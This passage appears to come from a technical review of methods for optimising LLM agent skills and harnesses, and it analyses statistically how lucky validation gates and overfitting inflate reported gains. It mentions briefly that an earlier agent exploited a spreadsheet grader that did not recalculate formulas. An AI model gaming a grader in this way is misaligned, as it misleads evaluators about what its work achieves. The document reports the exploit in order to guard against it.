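SpreadsheetBench accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The average gain across SearchQA, OfficeQA and DocVQA is 1.3 points, counting kept seeds as zero gain. The gains on SpreadsheetBench are comparable to SkillOpt's. GPT-5.5 reached 85.8% there, compared with 80.7% in SkillOpt's main results, although the test tasks may differ. A loop without SkillOpt's memo, slow update or record of rejected edits can apparently do as well on that benchmark.

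The optimised skill may not have caused GPT-5.5's loss on LiveMath. GPT-5.5 answered 45 of the 106 test questions correctly with that skill, and 52, 43 and 46 in three separate runs with the same seed skill. The loss of seven questions comes from comparing against the run that scored 52. Overfitting could also explain it, since GPT-5.5 answered two more of the 35 validation questions correctly with the optimised skill than with the seed.

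Only 55 of the 388 candidate skills set a new best validation score, and 38 of those came in the first four rounds. But of the 11 optimised skills that Liu and colleagues finally picked, six first appeared between rounds 6 and 9, so stopping after round 4 would have missed some useful skills.

All 11 selected skills came from runs in which the model saw failures. In one run that showed only successes, DeepSeek generalised from eight correct LiveMath answers and changed the required output from an option's letter to its full text. The validation score fell from 40.0 to 11.4, so the gate rejected the change.

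### Spending the same budget on more attempts

An optimisation run uses hundreds or thousands of attempts. A simpler way to use the same budget is to run the agent several times on each task and keep the best result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two approaches with roughly equal budgets. They studied an optimiser that rewrites the whole harness, including prompts, tools and skills, so the results apply only indirectly to methods that edit a single skill.

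The test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. In one experiment the agent had to judge its own work, and in the other it could run the benchmark's tests after each attempt. The average pass rates of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, in percent, were:

| Method | Agent judges its own work | At least one attempt passes the tests |
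|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness rewritten for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness rewritten separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Among the methods with five attempts, rewriting one harness for all tasks came last in both columns. The left column is closer to ordinary use, because a person who already had tests for every task could keep running the agent until the tests passed.

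Extra attempts must be paid for on every task, though, so an optimised harness could be cheaper in the long run if it helped on new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this by optimising on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on 10 others and testing it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after optimisation. Ten tasks are very few for choosing a version, and Wang and colleagues point out that a minimal harness is already enough for most of the tasks that models can solve, so there was little to gain.

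Agents scored higher on two sets of long computer games when they could rewrite their own harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player must discover. Letting the agent rewrite its skills, tools and memory while playing raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, compared with repeated play in a fixed harness. One tool the agents wrote compares successive frames. The gains were smaller on five games and simulators from EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. In both cases the agent improved its harness for one game at a time, so the results don't show that a single file would help with other games.

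Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for skills. They let GPT-5.5 attempt each test task several times with the seed skill and counted the task as solved if any attempt was right. On SearchQA, up to six attempts raised the score from 75.6 to 77.5, almost as high as the 77.9 the optimised skill scored with one attempt. On OfficeQA, repeated attempts equalled the optimised skill. On SpreadsheetBench, up to four attempts reached 54.8, compared with 85.8 for the optimised skill. This comparison favours repeated attempts, since in practice nobody tells the agent which of its answers is right.

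SpreadsheetBench is different because its failures are systematic. An agent that writes formulas where the grader reads only stored values, as the bakery's agent did, will usually do so on every attempt, and one sentence in the skill fixes it.

Two other studies compared optimised harnesses with the originals. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), the original harness and one optimised in the style of GEPA both solved 64.2% of ALFWorld games. A more elaborate optimiser reached 65.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two optimisers, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, ended below the starting harness in half of 24 combinations of harness and benchmark, by about ten points at worst. The researchers were promoting a competing method, so their choice of comparisons may not be neutral.

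### When optimisation helps

Optimisers have the most to gain when they start from a weak seed. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* started SkillOpt and GEPA from the single line "Solve the task." and used GPT-6-Luna as the target model. On AutoBench, a benchmark for agents, the pass rate rose from 25.0% to 43.3% with SkillOpt and 44.4% with GEPA, compared with 37.2% for a hand-written seed. Runs that started from the hand-written seed ended at 42.8% and 41.4%, so the optimisers made up for the expertise missing from the one-line seed. SkillOpt also arrived at the hand-written seed's instruction to verify the work. On τ³-bench, another benchmark for agents, the one-line seed already scored 65.3% and 68.0% in two test runs, close to the hand-written seed's 69.3%, and neither optimiser improved on it.

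Optimisation can also help when answers must follow strict rules of form, because a model can know the answer and still fail. In the two-model study, the researchers examined every MATH-500 problem on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right. In 12 of them, DeepSeek had run out of tokens under the one-line prompt before giving an answer. In the other six, it had given the right answer in a form that the grader didn't accept, such as an angle without its degree sign. The researchers found no case in which GEPA had corrected faulty reasoning.

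Some models lack a procedure that the task needs, most clearly on SpreadsheetBench, where the optimised skills spell out a whole workflow, from inspecting the workbook to reopening the saved file. Similarly, expert skills in SkillsBench helped least in software engineering, where models already know most of the procedures. Model size is a poor guide to how much a skill will help. SkillOpt's average gain over no skill was 26.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 23.5 for the much stronger GPT-5.5, but 12.7 for GPT-5.4.

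A strong optimiser model helps too, as Yang and colleagues found with two small target models. Their scores, with GEPA's from the main results added, were:

| Benchmark and target model | No skill | SkillOpt, own edits | SkillOpt, GPT-5.5's edits | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 35.4 | 42.5 | 37.2 |
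| SearchQA, GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.4-nano | 55.8 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

GPT-5.5 wrote better edits in every case, by 1.9 to 7.1 points.

When the small models edited their own skills, SkillOpt did worse than GEPA in three of the four cases. On SpreadsheetBench, the skill GPT-5.4-nano edited for itself also did worse than the expert-written one, which scored 41.8. The baseline description does not specify which model wrote GEPA's prompts. If it was GPT-5.5, the fair comparison is with the version of SkillOpt that uses the stronger editor, which beats GEPA in all four cases. If each small model wrote its own GEPA prompts, SkillOpt's lead in the main results may come largely from having a better editor.

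## How much of a measured gain is luck?

A model's results vary from run to run, so a skill's score can change even when nobody has edited the skill. An optimiser that keeps whatever scores higher will therefore sometimes keep an edit that did nothing. How often this happens depends on the size of the validation set, the number of candidates and how much the results on each task vary between runs.

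### The score of an unchanged skill

Suppose the bakery's 30 validation workbooks are all coin flips: the target model passes each one with probability 1/2, whatever the skill says. The number of passes then averages 15, with a standard deviation of

√(30 × 1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 2.74 workbooks, or 9.1 percentage points.

Now run the same skill a second time. Neither run has an advantage, so the second beats the first in half of the cases that are not ties:

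P(second run higher) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2.

The runs tie if both pass exactly k workbooks, for any k from 0 to 30. Adding up these cases gives

P(tie) = C(60, 30) / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.103,

where C(60, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 things from 60. The second run therefore scores strictly higher with probability (1 − 0.103) / 2 ≈ 0.45, and a gate that accepts any improvement would accept the unchanged skill almost half the time. SkillOpt never scores an identical file twice, but a candidate that differs by one harmless word gets a fresh set of coin flips.

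Luck inflates the measured gain further when an optimiser picks the best of many candidates. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If eight candidates are all as good as the seed, and their scores have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the best score will on average be 1.42 × 9.1 ≈ 13 points too high. On new workbooks, that candidate would be expected to pass 50%, like the rest.

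In general, the best of K equally good candidates looks better than it is by about

c(K) × √(v / n),

where n is the number of validation tasks, v is the average of p(1 − p) over those tasks, p is the chance of passing a task, and c(K) is the expected highest of K standard normal draws. The inflation in points comes to:

| Candidates tested | 30 coin-flip tasks | 200 coin-flip tasks | 30 tasks, of which 6 are coin flips |
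|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

More candidates add luck slowly, and more tasks remove it slowly. To halve the inflation, the validation set must be four times as large.

The same reasoning predicts how many useless edits a strict gate will accept. After t candidates there are t + 1 scores, including the seed's. If all the skills are equally good, each score is equally likely to be the highest, so, ignoring ties, the gate accepts candidate t with probability 1/(t + 1). Over 40 candidates that adds up to about 3.3 acceptances. SkillOpt accepted four of the 40 candidates in its SearchQA run, about as many as we would expect if all the skills were equally good, although Yang and colleagues cite the low count in the gate's favour. The SearchQA skill's test score is better evidence that it works. It was 9.6 points higher than with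 no skill, and luck on the validation questions cannot explain that gain because the test questions played no part in accepting the edits.

### Why real tasks are less random than coins

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for a task the model passes nine times out of ten, and zero for a task it always passes or always fails. Real validation sets contain many tasks of the last kind. If 24 of the bakery's 30 workbooks always have the same result and the other six are coin flips, an unchanged skill beats its earlier score 39% of the time instead of 45%. The best of eight then looks about 6 points better than it is (last column of the table).

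*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, a study from Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, counted the test tasks that the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sometimes passed and sometimes failed with an unchanged skill on three benchmarks of long tasks. The count was 1 of 18 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 of 75 on τ³-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, and 22 of 120 on AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows.

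The researchers described the spread of difficulties with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The fitted curves are highest near 0 and 1. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the average of p(1 − p) is ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)), or about 0.08 on τ³-bench and 0.06 on AutomationBench, compared with 0.25 for fair coin flips. With 30 tasks, a single score still has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of eight unchanged skills would look 6 to 7 points better than it is. Many of the gains reported for optimisers are no larger than this.

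### The winner's curse

The bias is well known outside AI. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because errors in its favour helped it get chosen. This is the winner's curse, which they call the optimizer's curse.

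With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the paper first reported, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%.

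A gate is reliable when one candidate is much better than the others. This happens on SpreadsheetBench, where the rule about writing static values fixes a failure that recurs on nearly every attempt. The gate is much less reliable late in a run, when the candidates differ from the current skill by a point or two and chance moves each score by five points.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before measuring. Suppose experience with earlier optimisation runs suggests that the true effects of edits are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 30 coin-flip tasks, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, and the usual formula keeps

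3² / (3² + 9.1²) ≈ 0.10

of the measured gain. A candidate that looks 13 points better would then have an expected gain of 1.3 points. With the smaller error of about 5.2 points on τ³-bench, the formula keeps a quarter. The correction needs a believable estimate of how much edits usually help, which few teams have.

### Using the same tasks again and again

If eight candidates are written in advance, a statistician can correct for the eight comparisons. This is harder with an optimiser, which writes each candidate after seeing how the earlier ones scored. The candidates then depend on the validation tasks, which researchers call adaptive reuse.

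In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. They split the points into a training half and a holdout half, which corresponds to a validation set. An analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on the training half and kept those whose correlation had the same sign, and was large enough, on the holdout half. The 500 strongest then voted on each label. This rule scored over 63% on both halves, although no rule can do better than 50% on new data. The holdout score was inflated because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the attributes. An optimiser does something similar when it keeps edits one after another because each raised the validation score, and then reports the finished skill's score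 on the same tasks.

Their solution, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, gives the analyst as little information about the holdout as possible. For each question it compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout:

1. If the two are close, within a threshold to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the result holds up.
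2. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from an overfitting budget B.
3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy within the chosen threshold, 4 points, of the truth. Dwork and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − β, all of Thresholdout's answers to m questions are within τ of the true values as long as the budget lasts, if the holdout has at least about

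(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

examples, up to a constant factor. The first term is roughly what m questions fixed in advance would need, and the second is the price of letting the analyst adapt. The number of questions can even grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit.

But validation sets for skills are far too small to meet this standard. For 40 candidates, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the first term alone is about 2,700 tasks. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in their experiment than the proof requires.

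A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a result fails to hold up on the holdout, and stops after a fixed number of yes answers. A short record of mostly identical answers reveals little about the holdout, so later questions are nearly as safe as if the data were new.

### The Ladder and SkillOpt's gate

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a rule for a closely related problem. Companies such as Kaggle run machine learning competitions in which teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Teams can use those scores to tune their next submission to the leaderboard's data. The Ladder works as follows:

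1. It stores the best score so far.
2. If a new submission beats that score by more than a step size η, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old score again, so the team learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve only about 1/η times. Li and colleagues used a similar count to limit how many updates the gate in their optimiser, VALVE, can accept. In the Ladder, the count limits how much a team can learn about the hidden data. If a team makes k submissions and the leaderboard uses n examples, the error of the best published score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). No method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k / n)^(1/2). On an ordinary leaderboard, which publishes every score almost exactly, the error can grow like √(k/n).

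Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no machine learning. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50% and submits their majority vote. On 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon reported scores far better than chance, although the submissions were still random guesses, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

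SkillOpt's gate looks like the Ladder. Both remember a best score and change it only when a new one is higher. They differ in three ways:

| | The Ladder | SkillOpt's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to replace the best score | A gain larger than a set margin | Any gain, even one task |
| What the submitter learns after a failure | The old best score | The size of the drop, for the rest of the epoch |
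| Resubmitting the same thing in other words | Same predictions, same score | New attempts, new score |

The size of the required gain matters most. A fixed step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It accepts a submission only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, calculated from the two submissions' results on each example. This is roughly a test at the 0.15 significance level. They describe it as a heuristic, because the submissions depend on earlier results and the rule makes many comparisons.

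The bakery's passes rose from 17 to 19 out of 30, a gain of 6.7 points. Under the paired version, the rule's decision depends on how many workbooks the edit repaired and how many it broke. If it repaired two and broke none, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points and the rule accepts the edit. If it repaired six and broke four, the standard error is 10.6 points and the rule rejects it. SkillOpt accepts the edit in either case.

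The second difference is that the record of rejected edits gives the optimiser model the scores that the Ladder withholds. These scores reveal something about the validation tasks in principle, but the record covers only one epoch, and using it to write better spreadsheet rules is nothing like the majority-vote attack. Removing the whole record lowered performance in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They did not try a version that reports the failed edits without the scores, which would have shown whether the record is still useful without its risky part.

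The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful for a small validation set. With 30 tasks and 40 candidates, no step size brings the error bound below 100 points. The theorem does help explain why overfitting to a holdout is often mild. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best are already following the Ladder without knowing it.

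Running several optimisations against the same tasks weakens this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one person uses M accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M. Separate optimisation runs that share a validation set are much like separate accounts, particularly when researchers keep the run with the best validation score.

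Yang and colleagues defend their gate by plotting validation and test scores across epochs on SpreadsheetBench, SearchQA and LiveMath. They report that the two scores move together, so the gate tends to choose skills that also work on new tasks. This is reasonable evidence for those runs, two of which involved large gains or a validation set of 200 questions, but weaker support for using a strict gate on 30 long tasks.

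### Replaying the gates on unchanged skills

The Shanghai study tested that situation with three optimisers: GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, which proposes small edits and adapts their size as it goes. The target models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, both run in the OpenCode harness. The validation sets had 30 tasks each, except the one for Terminal-Bench, which had nine. All runs started from the same public, hand-written skill, which tells the agent to do a fresh, complete check before it claims to have finished.

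The researchers' method, BiPA (Bipartite Attribution), includes a test of how much gain an optimiser's gate would report if no edit did anything:

1. Estimate how likely the seed is to pass each validation task, using its recorded results and the fitted spread of difficulties.
2. Draw a pass or fail on every task for as many imaginary candidates as the real run tested, all with the seed's own chances.
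3. Apply the optimiser's acceptance rule to these scores and note the gain it reports.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the gain is at least as large as the one in the real run.

A gate that accepts any higher score accepted a candidate identical to its parent in 24% of single comparisons on Terminal-Bench, 41% on τ³-bench and 39% on AutomationBench. The Terminal-Bench rate is lowest because, with nine tasks, two runs of the same skill tie about half the time.

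In the real DeepSeek runs, the reported validation gains from SkillOpt and GEPA were 3 to 17 points. Unchanged candidates showed gains at least that large in 56 to 94% of replays. The reported gains from SkillAdam were 20 to 40 points, but it scores each step on about ten tasks, and the researchers added up the gains of its accepted edits, so the total includes every lucky gain. Unchanged candidates matched its totals in 25 to 88% of replays.

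Part of this luck came from the starting point. Each DeepSeek run of SkillOpt and GEPA happened to measure its gain from the seed's lowest recorded validation score, and the seed's other runs passed one to five more tasks. When the researchers drew the starting score at random, unchanged skills showed an average gain of only 0.6 to 2.3 tasks at the gate. Luck alone was then unlikely to produce the gains of four and five tasks on τ³-bench, with probabilities between 2 and 17%. The replay therefore shows that luck could have produced the gains if the baseline was unlucky, but results on the test tasks are needed to tell whether it did.

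The agents attempted every test task three times with each skill. The table gives the seed's pass rate in percent, the gap between its best and worst run, and the change in points with each optimised skill:

| Model and benchmark | Seed | Gap between seed's runs | GEPA | SkillOpt | SkillAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench | 75.9 | 5.6 | −1.9 | −11.1 | −7.4 |
| DeepSeek, τ³-bench | 76.4 | 4.0 | −0.9 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
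| DeepSeek, AutomationBench | 45.0 | 8.4 | −0.8 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 68.6 | 5.9 | seed kept | seed kept | +5.9 |
| Luna, τ³-bench | 69.3 | 8.0 | −4.0 | −6.2 | −4.4 |
| Luna, AutomationBench | 37.2 | 5.8 | +4.2 | +5.6 | +6.4 |

Averaged over all their test tasks, the 16 new skills had a pass rate 0.1 points above the seed's, and the researchers put the upper end of the plausible range at 1.6 points. The new skills also made the agents read about 16% more input tokens. The agents could benefit from instructions, since the hand-written seed beat having no skill in five of the six rows, by 2.7 to 9.7 points.

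The task-by-task results also look like luck. On 12.5% of validation tasks, the seed failed and the skills from SkillOpt and GEPA succeeded, and on 2.7% the reverse happened. On the test sets, these shares were 8.9% and 6.9%. Two test runs of the seed itself differ by 1.9 to 7.8% of tasks in each direction.

GPT-6-Luna on AutomationBench is the exception. All three optimisers gained there, although only SkillAdam's gain of 6.4 points was larger than the gap between the seed's own runs. With the skills from GEPA and SkillOpt, 15 to 16% of all test tasks went from failed to solved, and 4 to 8% went from solved to failed. Their validation scores had moved by only one and two tasks, so the gate accepted these real improvements on evidence no better than it had for the useless ones.

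The same two optimisers wrote skills for Luna from the one-line seed "Solve the task.", and these also beat the hand-written seed on this benchmark. With these skills, the agent changed data one operation at a time, whereas with the hand-written seed it made nearly half of its changes in the same turn as another change. The researchers think this difference probably caused the gain, but each optimiser ran only once and the skills contained other new rules. With DeepSeek, the optimised skills also made the agent work one change at a time, but the pass rate did not rise.

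The study usually ran SkillOpt for one pass through the training tasks instead of the default four, so it tested only four or five candidates. The slow update and the optimiser model's memo, which need more than one epoch, were used in only one run. A longer run might have found better edits, but it would also have created more chances for a candidate to score well by luck on the same 30 tasks. The seed was also good, whereas Yang and colleagues' largest gains were on tasks where the model started without a procedure that it needed.

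### Asking for a clearer win

The Shanghai researchers simulated several stricter rules for the gate, meant to accept fewer edits that score well only by luck. They also simulated an edit that truly solves two more validation tasks, to see whether the stricter rules would reject good edits too.

The first rule sets a minimum margin, large enough that an unchanged candidate reaches it at most 5% of the time. The margin is a lead of two tasks on Terminal-Bench, five on τ³-bench and four on AutomationBench. The rule accepted about 3% of unchanged candidates, but only 14 to 21% of the good edits on τ³-bench and AutomationBench. It would have refused 29 of the 30 edits that the optimisers kept in the real DeepSeek runs.

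Another rule accepts a candidate only if it wins on two separate runs of the validation set. An unchanged candidate has to be lucky both times, so its chance of being accepted is roughly the square of its chance on a single run. For τ³-bench that is 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17%, which matches the simulation. The rates for Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench were 6% and 15%. The rule kept 94% of good edits on Terminal-Bench, 55% on τ³-bench and 62% on AutomationBench. This seems the better compromise, although it doubles the testing for any candidate that wins the first run and still rejects nearly half of the good edits on τ³-bench.

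Adding up the passes from three runs and accepting any higher total does not help. In the simulation, this rule accepted 34 to 45% of unchanged candidates, more than it did with a single run, because totals over three runs tie less often. Extra runs reduce the noise, but a gate that accepts any lead will still accept an unchanged skill nearly half the time.

Detecting small gains takes many runs. With the τ³-bench difficulties, the results of two runs on a task differ about 16% of the time. By the standard formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level, an optimiser would need about 400 paired attempts to have an 80% chance of confirming an edit that truly adds 5 points. That means running a 30-task validation set about 13 times with each skill, original and edited, and the result would still be weak evidence about tasks outside the set.

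### Dropping the gate

By contrast, *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026), the successor to EvoSkill, has no rejection step. It attempts each training task three times so that the optimiser can tell a recurring failure from a chance one.

Before a run, an agent called the benchmark adaptor turns the user's description of the tasks into a fixed list, split into training, validation and test sets. A solver, the target model in Claude Code, first attempts the tasks without a skill. An evolver, which acts as the optimiser model, then reads the training attempts and their scores and writes a folder of skills. The solver tries again with these skills, and the evolver revises them. The published experiments planned three such epochs. The evolver works in one continuous session with a command line, so it can open a workbook, recalculate it and check an explanation before writing a rule. It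 never sees the validation results. The system accepts every version and tests the last one, but the evolver keeps all earlier versions and can undo a change that made things worse.

Huang and colleagues argue that a gate with one attempt per task throws away good edits. In most of their runs with detailed feedback, 7 to 21% of tasks on SpreadsheetBench v2 and 16 to 53% on the banking part of τ³-bench passed on some of the three attempts and failed on others. In the same experiments, SkillOpt and SkillBoost, a rival that keeps a skill only if more training tasks pass and few newly fail, rejected several candidates, each because of a difference of two tasks or fewer. One SkillOpt candidate passed 17 validation workbooks against 19 for the current skill. Another set of attempts could have reversed any of these rejections, but that is equally true of the decisions to accept, and it does not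 show that the rejected edits were good.

They compared the three systems on 104 held-out SpreadsheetBench v2 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the solver, using a grader that recalculates every formula because an earlier version had exploited one that did not. They also used 31 held-out banking tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the solver. Sonnet 5.5 wrote the edits in all the runs in the table, and the solver made three attempts per task. The number of successful attempts was:

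| System | SpreadsheetBench v2, detailed feedback | SpreadsheetBench v2, pass or fail only | Banking, detailed feedback | Banking, pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 81 of 312 | 81 of 312 | 26 of 93 | 26 of 93 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 | 36 | 23 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 | 43 | 37 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 | 48 | 41 |

With detailed feedback, EvoSkill v2 beat the better of SkillOpt and SkillBoost by 7.7 percentage points on spreadsheets and 5.4 on banking. But the systems received different feedback. On spreadsheets, EvoSkill v2's evolver could read the complete expected workbooks for the training tasks, while SkillOpt's optimiser model received only the wrong cells with their correct values, and SkillBoost's only the first wrong cell. On banking, EvoSkill v2's evolver could read each training task's customer script and the expected tool calls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge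 that these differences make it hard to attribute the gains to the loop itself. When all three systems received only pass-or-fail feedback, EvoSkill v2 had two fewer successes than SkillOpt on spreadsheets and four more on banking.

Those margins are small for the number of tasks. On spreadsheets, Sonnet without a skill failed all three attempts at nine in ten of the held-out tasks it failed at least once, so the 312 attempts provide much less independent evidence than attempts at 312 different tasks would. The banking comparison uses 31 tasks, and a 5.4-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points even if all 93 attempts were independent. Each comparison also uses a single optimisation run per system, so part of the difference between two systems could come from a lucky or unlucky run.

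EvoSkill v2's cost advantage is clearer when feedback is limited to pass or fail. On spreadsheets, its evolver cost $0.53, against $6.65 for SkillOpt's optimiser model. With detailed feedback on the same benchmark, the evolver cost more than SkillOpt's optimiser ($12.84 against $8.56) but less per point gained. These figures exclude the solver's attempts, and EvoSkill v2 makes three per task. EvoSkill v2 also let a weaker model improve its own skills. With Haiku 5.5 as both solver and evolver, successes on banking rose from 26 to 46 with detailed feedback and to 33 with pass or fail only.

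None of this isolates the effect of dropping the gate, because EvoSkill v2 also differs from SkillOpt in having tools, a continuous session and several attempts per training task. The closest thing to a test compares the skills Huang and colleagues kept, from the last epoch, with those from the epoch with the best validation score. In four of six runs these were the same. In another, the earlier skills had 111 successes on the held-out spreadsheets instead of 126, and in the last they had one more success on banking. This comparison involves choosing among only three finished versions, which leaves little room for luck or a gate to affect the result.

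In the VALVE experiments, by contrast, a gate that ran each validation task three times raised scores on new tasks by 14 points. But VALVE added rules over about a thousand tasks per project, whereas EvoSkill v2 revises its folder only a few times, with all the earlier evidence available, so a bad rule has less time to do harm. Huang and colleagues did not test an evolver like EvoSkill v2 with a gate that ran each task three times, which would show whether the gate itself or the noise in its scores was the problem.

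## Do optimised skills carry over to tasks, models and harnesses they were not trained on?

An edit can raise the training score by luck, or for a real reason that doesn't apply to new tasks. Suppose the bakery's optimiser model writes a rule that orders are always on a sheet called "Orders". The rule helps on the training workbooks but fails on one from a café that calls the sheet "Week 12". Researchers call this second problem skill overfitting.

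A lower score on test tasks doesn't prove overfitting, because the test tasks may simply be harder. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, therefore compare each skill with the same agent working without one. Write a(s) for the agent's mean score with the skill s and a(∅) for its score with no skill. In percentage points,

training gain = 100 × [a(s) − a(∅)] on the training tasks

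test gain = 100 × [a(s) − a(∅)] on the test tasks

retention = test gain − training gain.

Suppose the bakery's agent passes 40% of the training workbooks without a skill and 65% with one. On new workbooks, it passes 30% without the skill and 45% with it. The training gain is 25 points and the test gain is 15, so the retention, which is the test gain minus the training gain, is −10. The score with the skill falls by 20 points between the two sets, but 10 of those points are because the new workbooks are harder. Piao and colleagues call a skill overfit if it has a training gain and negative retention, and harmful if its test gain is below zero.

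### Six methods on the same tasks

Piao and colleagues at Osaka University compared six ways of producing a skill on six benchmarks. One model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, wrote all the skills and did all the tasks. The methods were SkillOpt, EvoSkill, GEPA, Trace2Skill, the optimiser from *SkillGen* (2026) and having the model write a skill once without revising it. The benchmarks were SpreadsheetBench, SWE-bench Verified, HealthBench (clinicians' questions, answered with a literature search), SciVisAgentBench (scientific visualisations) and two sets of R programming tasks that the researchers built, RBioBench Clinical and RBioBench Omics. The two R sets shared one training run.

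Of the 36 final skills, 21 had a training gain. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 skills did worse than no skill on the test tasks. The averages for the 21 skills, in points, were:

| Benchmark | Skills with a training gain | Average training gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
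| HealthBench | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| RBioBench Clinical | 1 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| RBioBench Omics | 1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| SciVisAgentBench | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 21 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

About half of the gain survived. This is a better result than in the Shanghai study, where new skills gained 0.1 points on average. Similarity between training and test tasks doesn't explain where gains survived. The skills kept a third of their gain on the spreadsheet test tasks, which use the same kinds of operation as the training tasks, but nearly all of it on HealthBench, which tests medical specialties that were absent from training.

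The counts of five, 13 and three are coarse. Four of the five skills that kept everything have a retention of less than half a point, and the fifth passed one more task in each set than the agent did without a skill. Some of the loss is probably not overfitting. The skill that the model wrote once, with no rounds of fixing training failures, still lost 5 points of its gain on both SpreadsheetBench and SWE-bench. The agent without a skill also did much worse on these test sets than on the training tasks, so there may have been fewer tasks that any skill could help it pass.

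Retention is also a poor guide to which skill to use. On SpreadsheetBench, SkillOpt kept only half of its 25-point training gain on the test set, but its test score of 40.0% was the best of the six methods.

On RBioBench, the agent passed 25% of the validation tasks with SkillOpt's final skill and 45% with no skill. SkillOpt's gate prevents a run that starts with no skill from ending with a lower validation score, so either this run started from a harmful skill or its setup differed from the usual one.

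### What overfitting looks like in the text

Two edits from that SkillOpt run both raised the training score but had opposite effects on new tasks. In round 2, the optimiser model added general checks, such as verifying that all required files exist and counting rows and columns. The training score rose by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, it changed a rule to create summary files when a task required them into a rule to create one for every task. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5.

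With 40 test tasks, a 5-point fall is only two tasks, and the run's final skill was much worse than no skill, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the mistake is easy to recognise, because the new rule fixed a few failures and then applied to every task, including those that didn't ask for a summary. Piao and colleagues found similar rules in other skills that carried over badly. One skill prescribed the same column names and output file for every task, and another imposed the same checklist.

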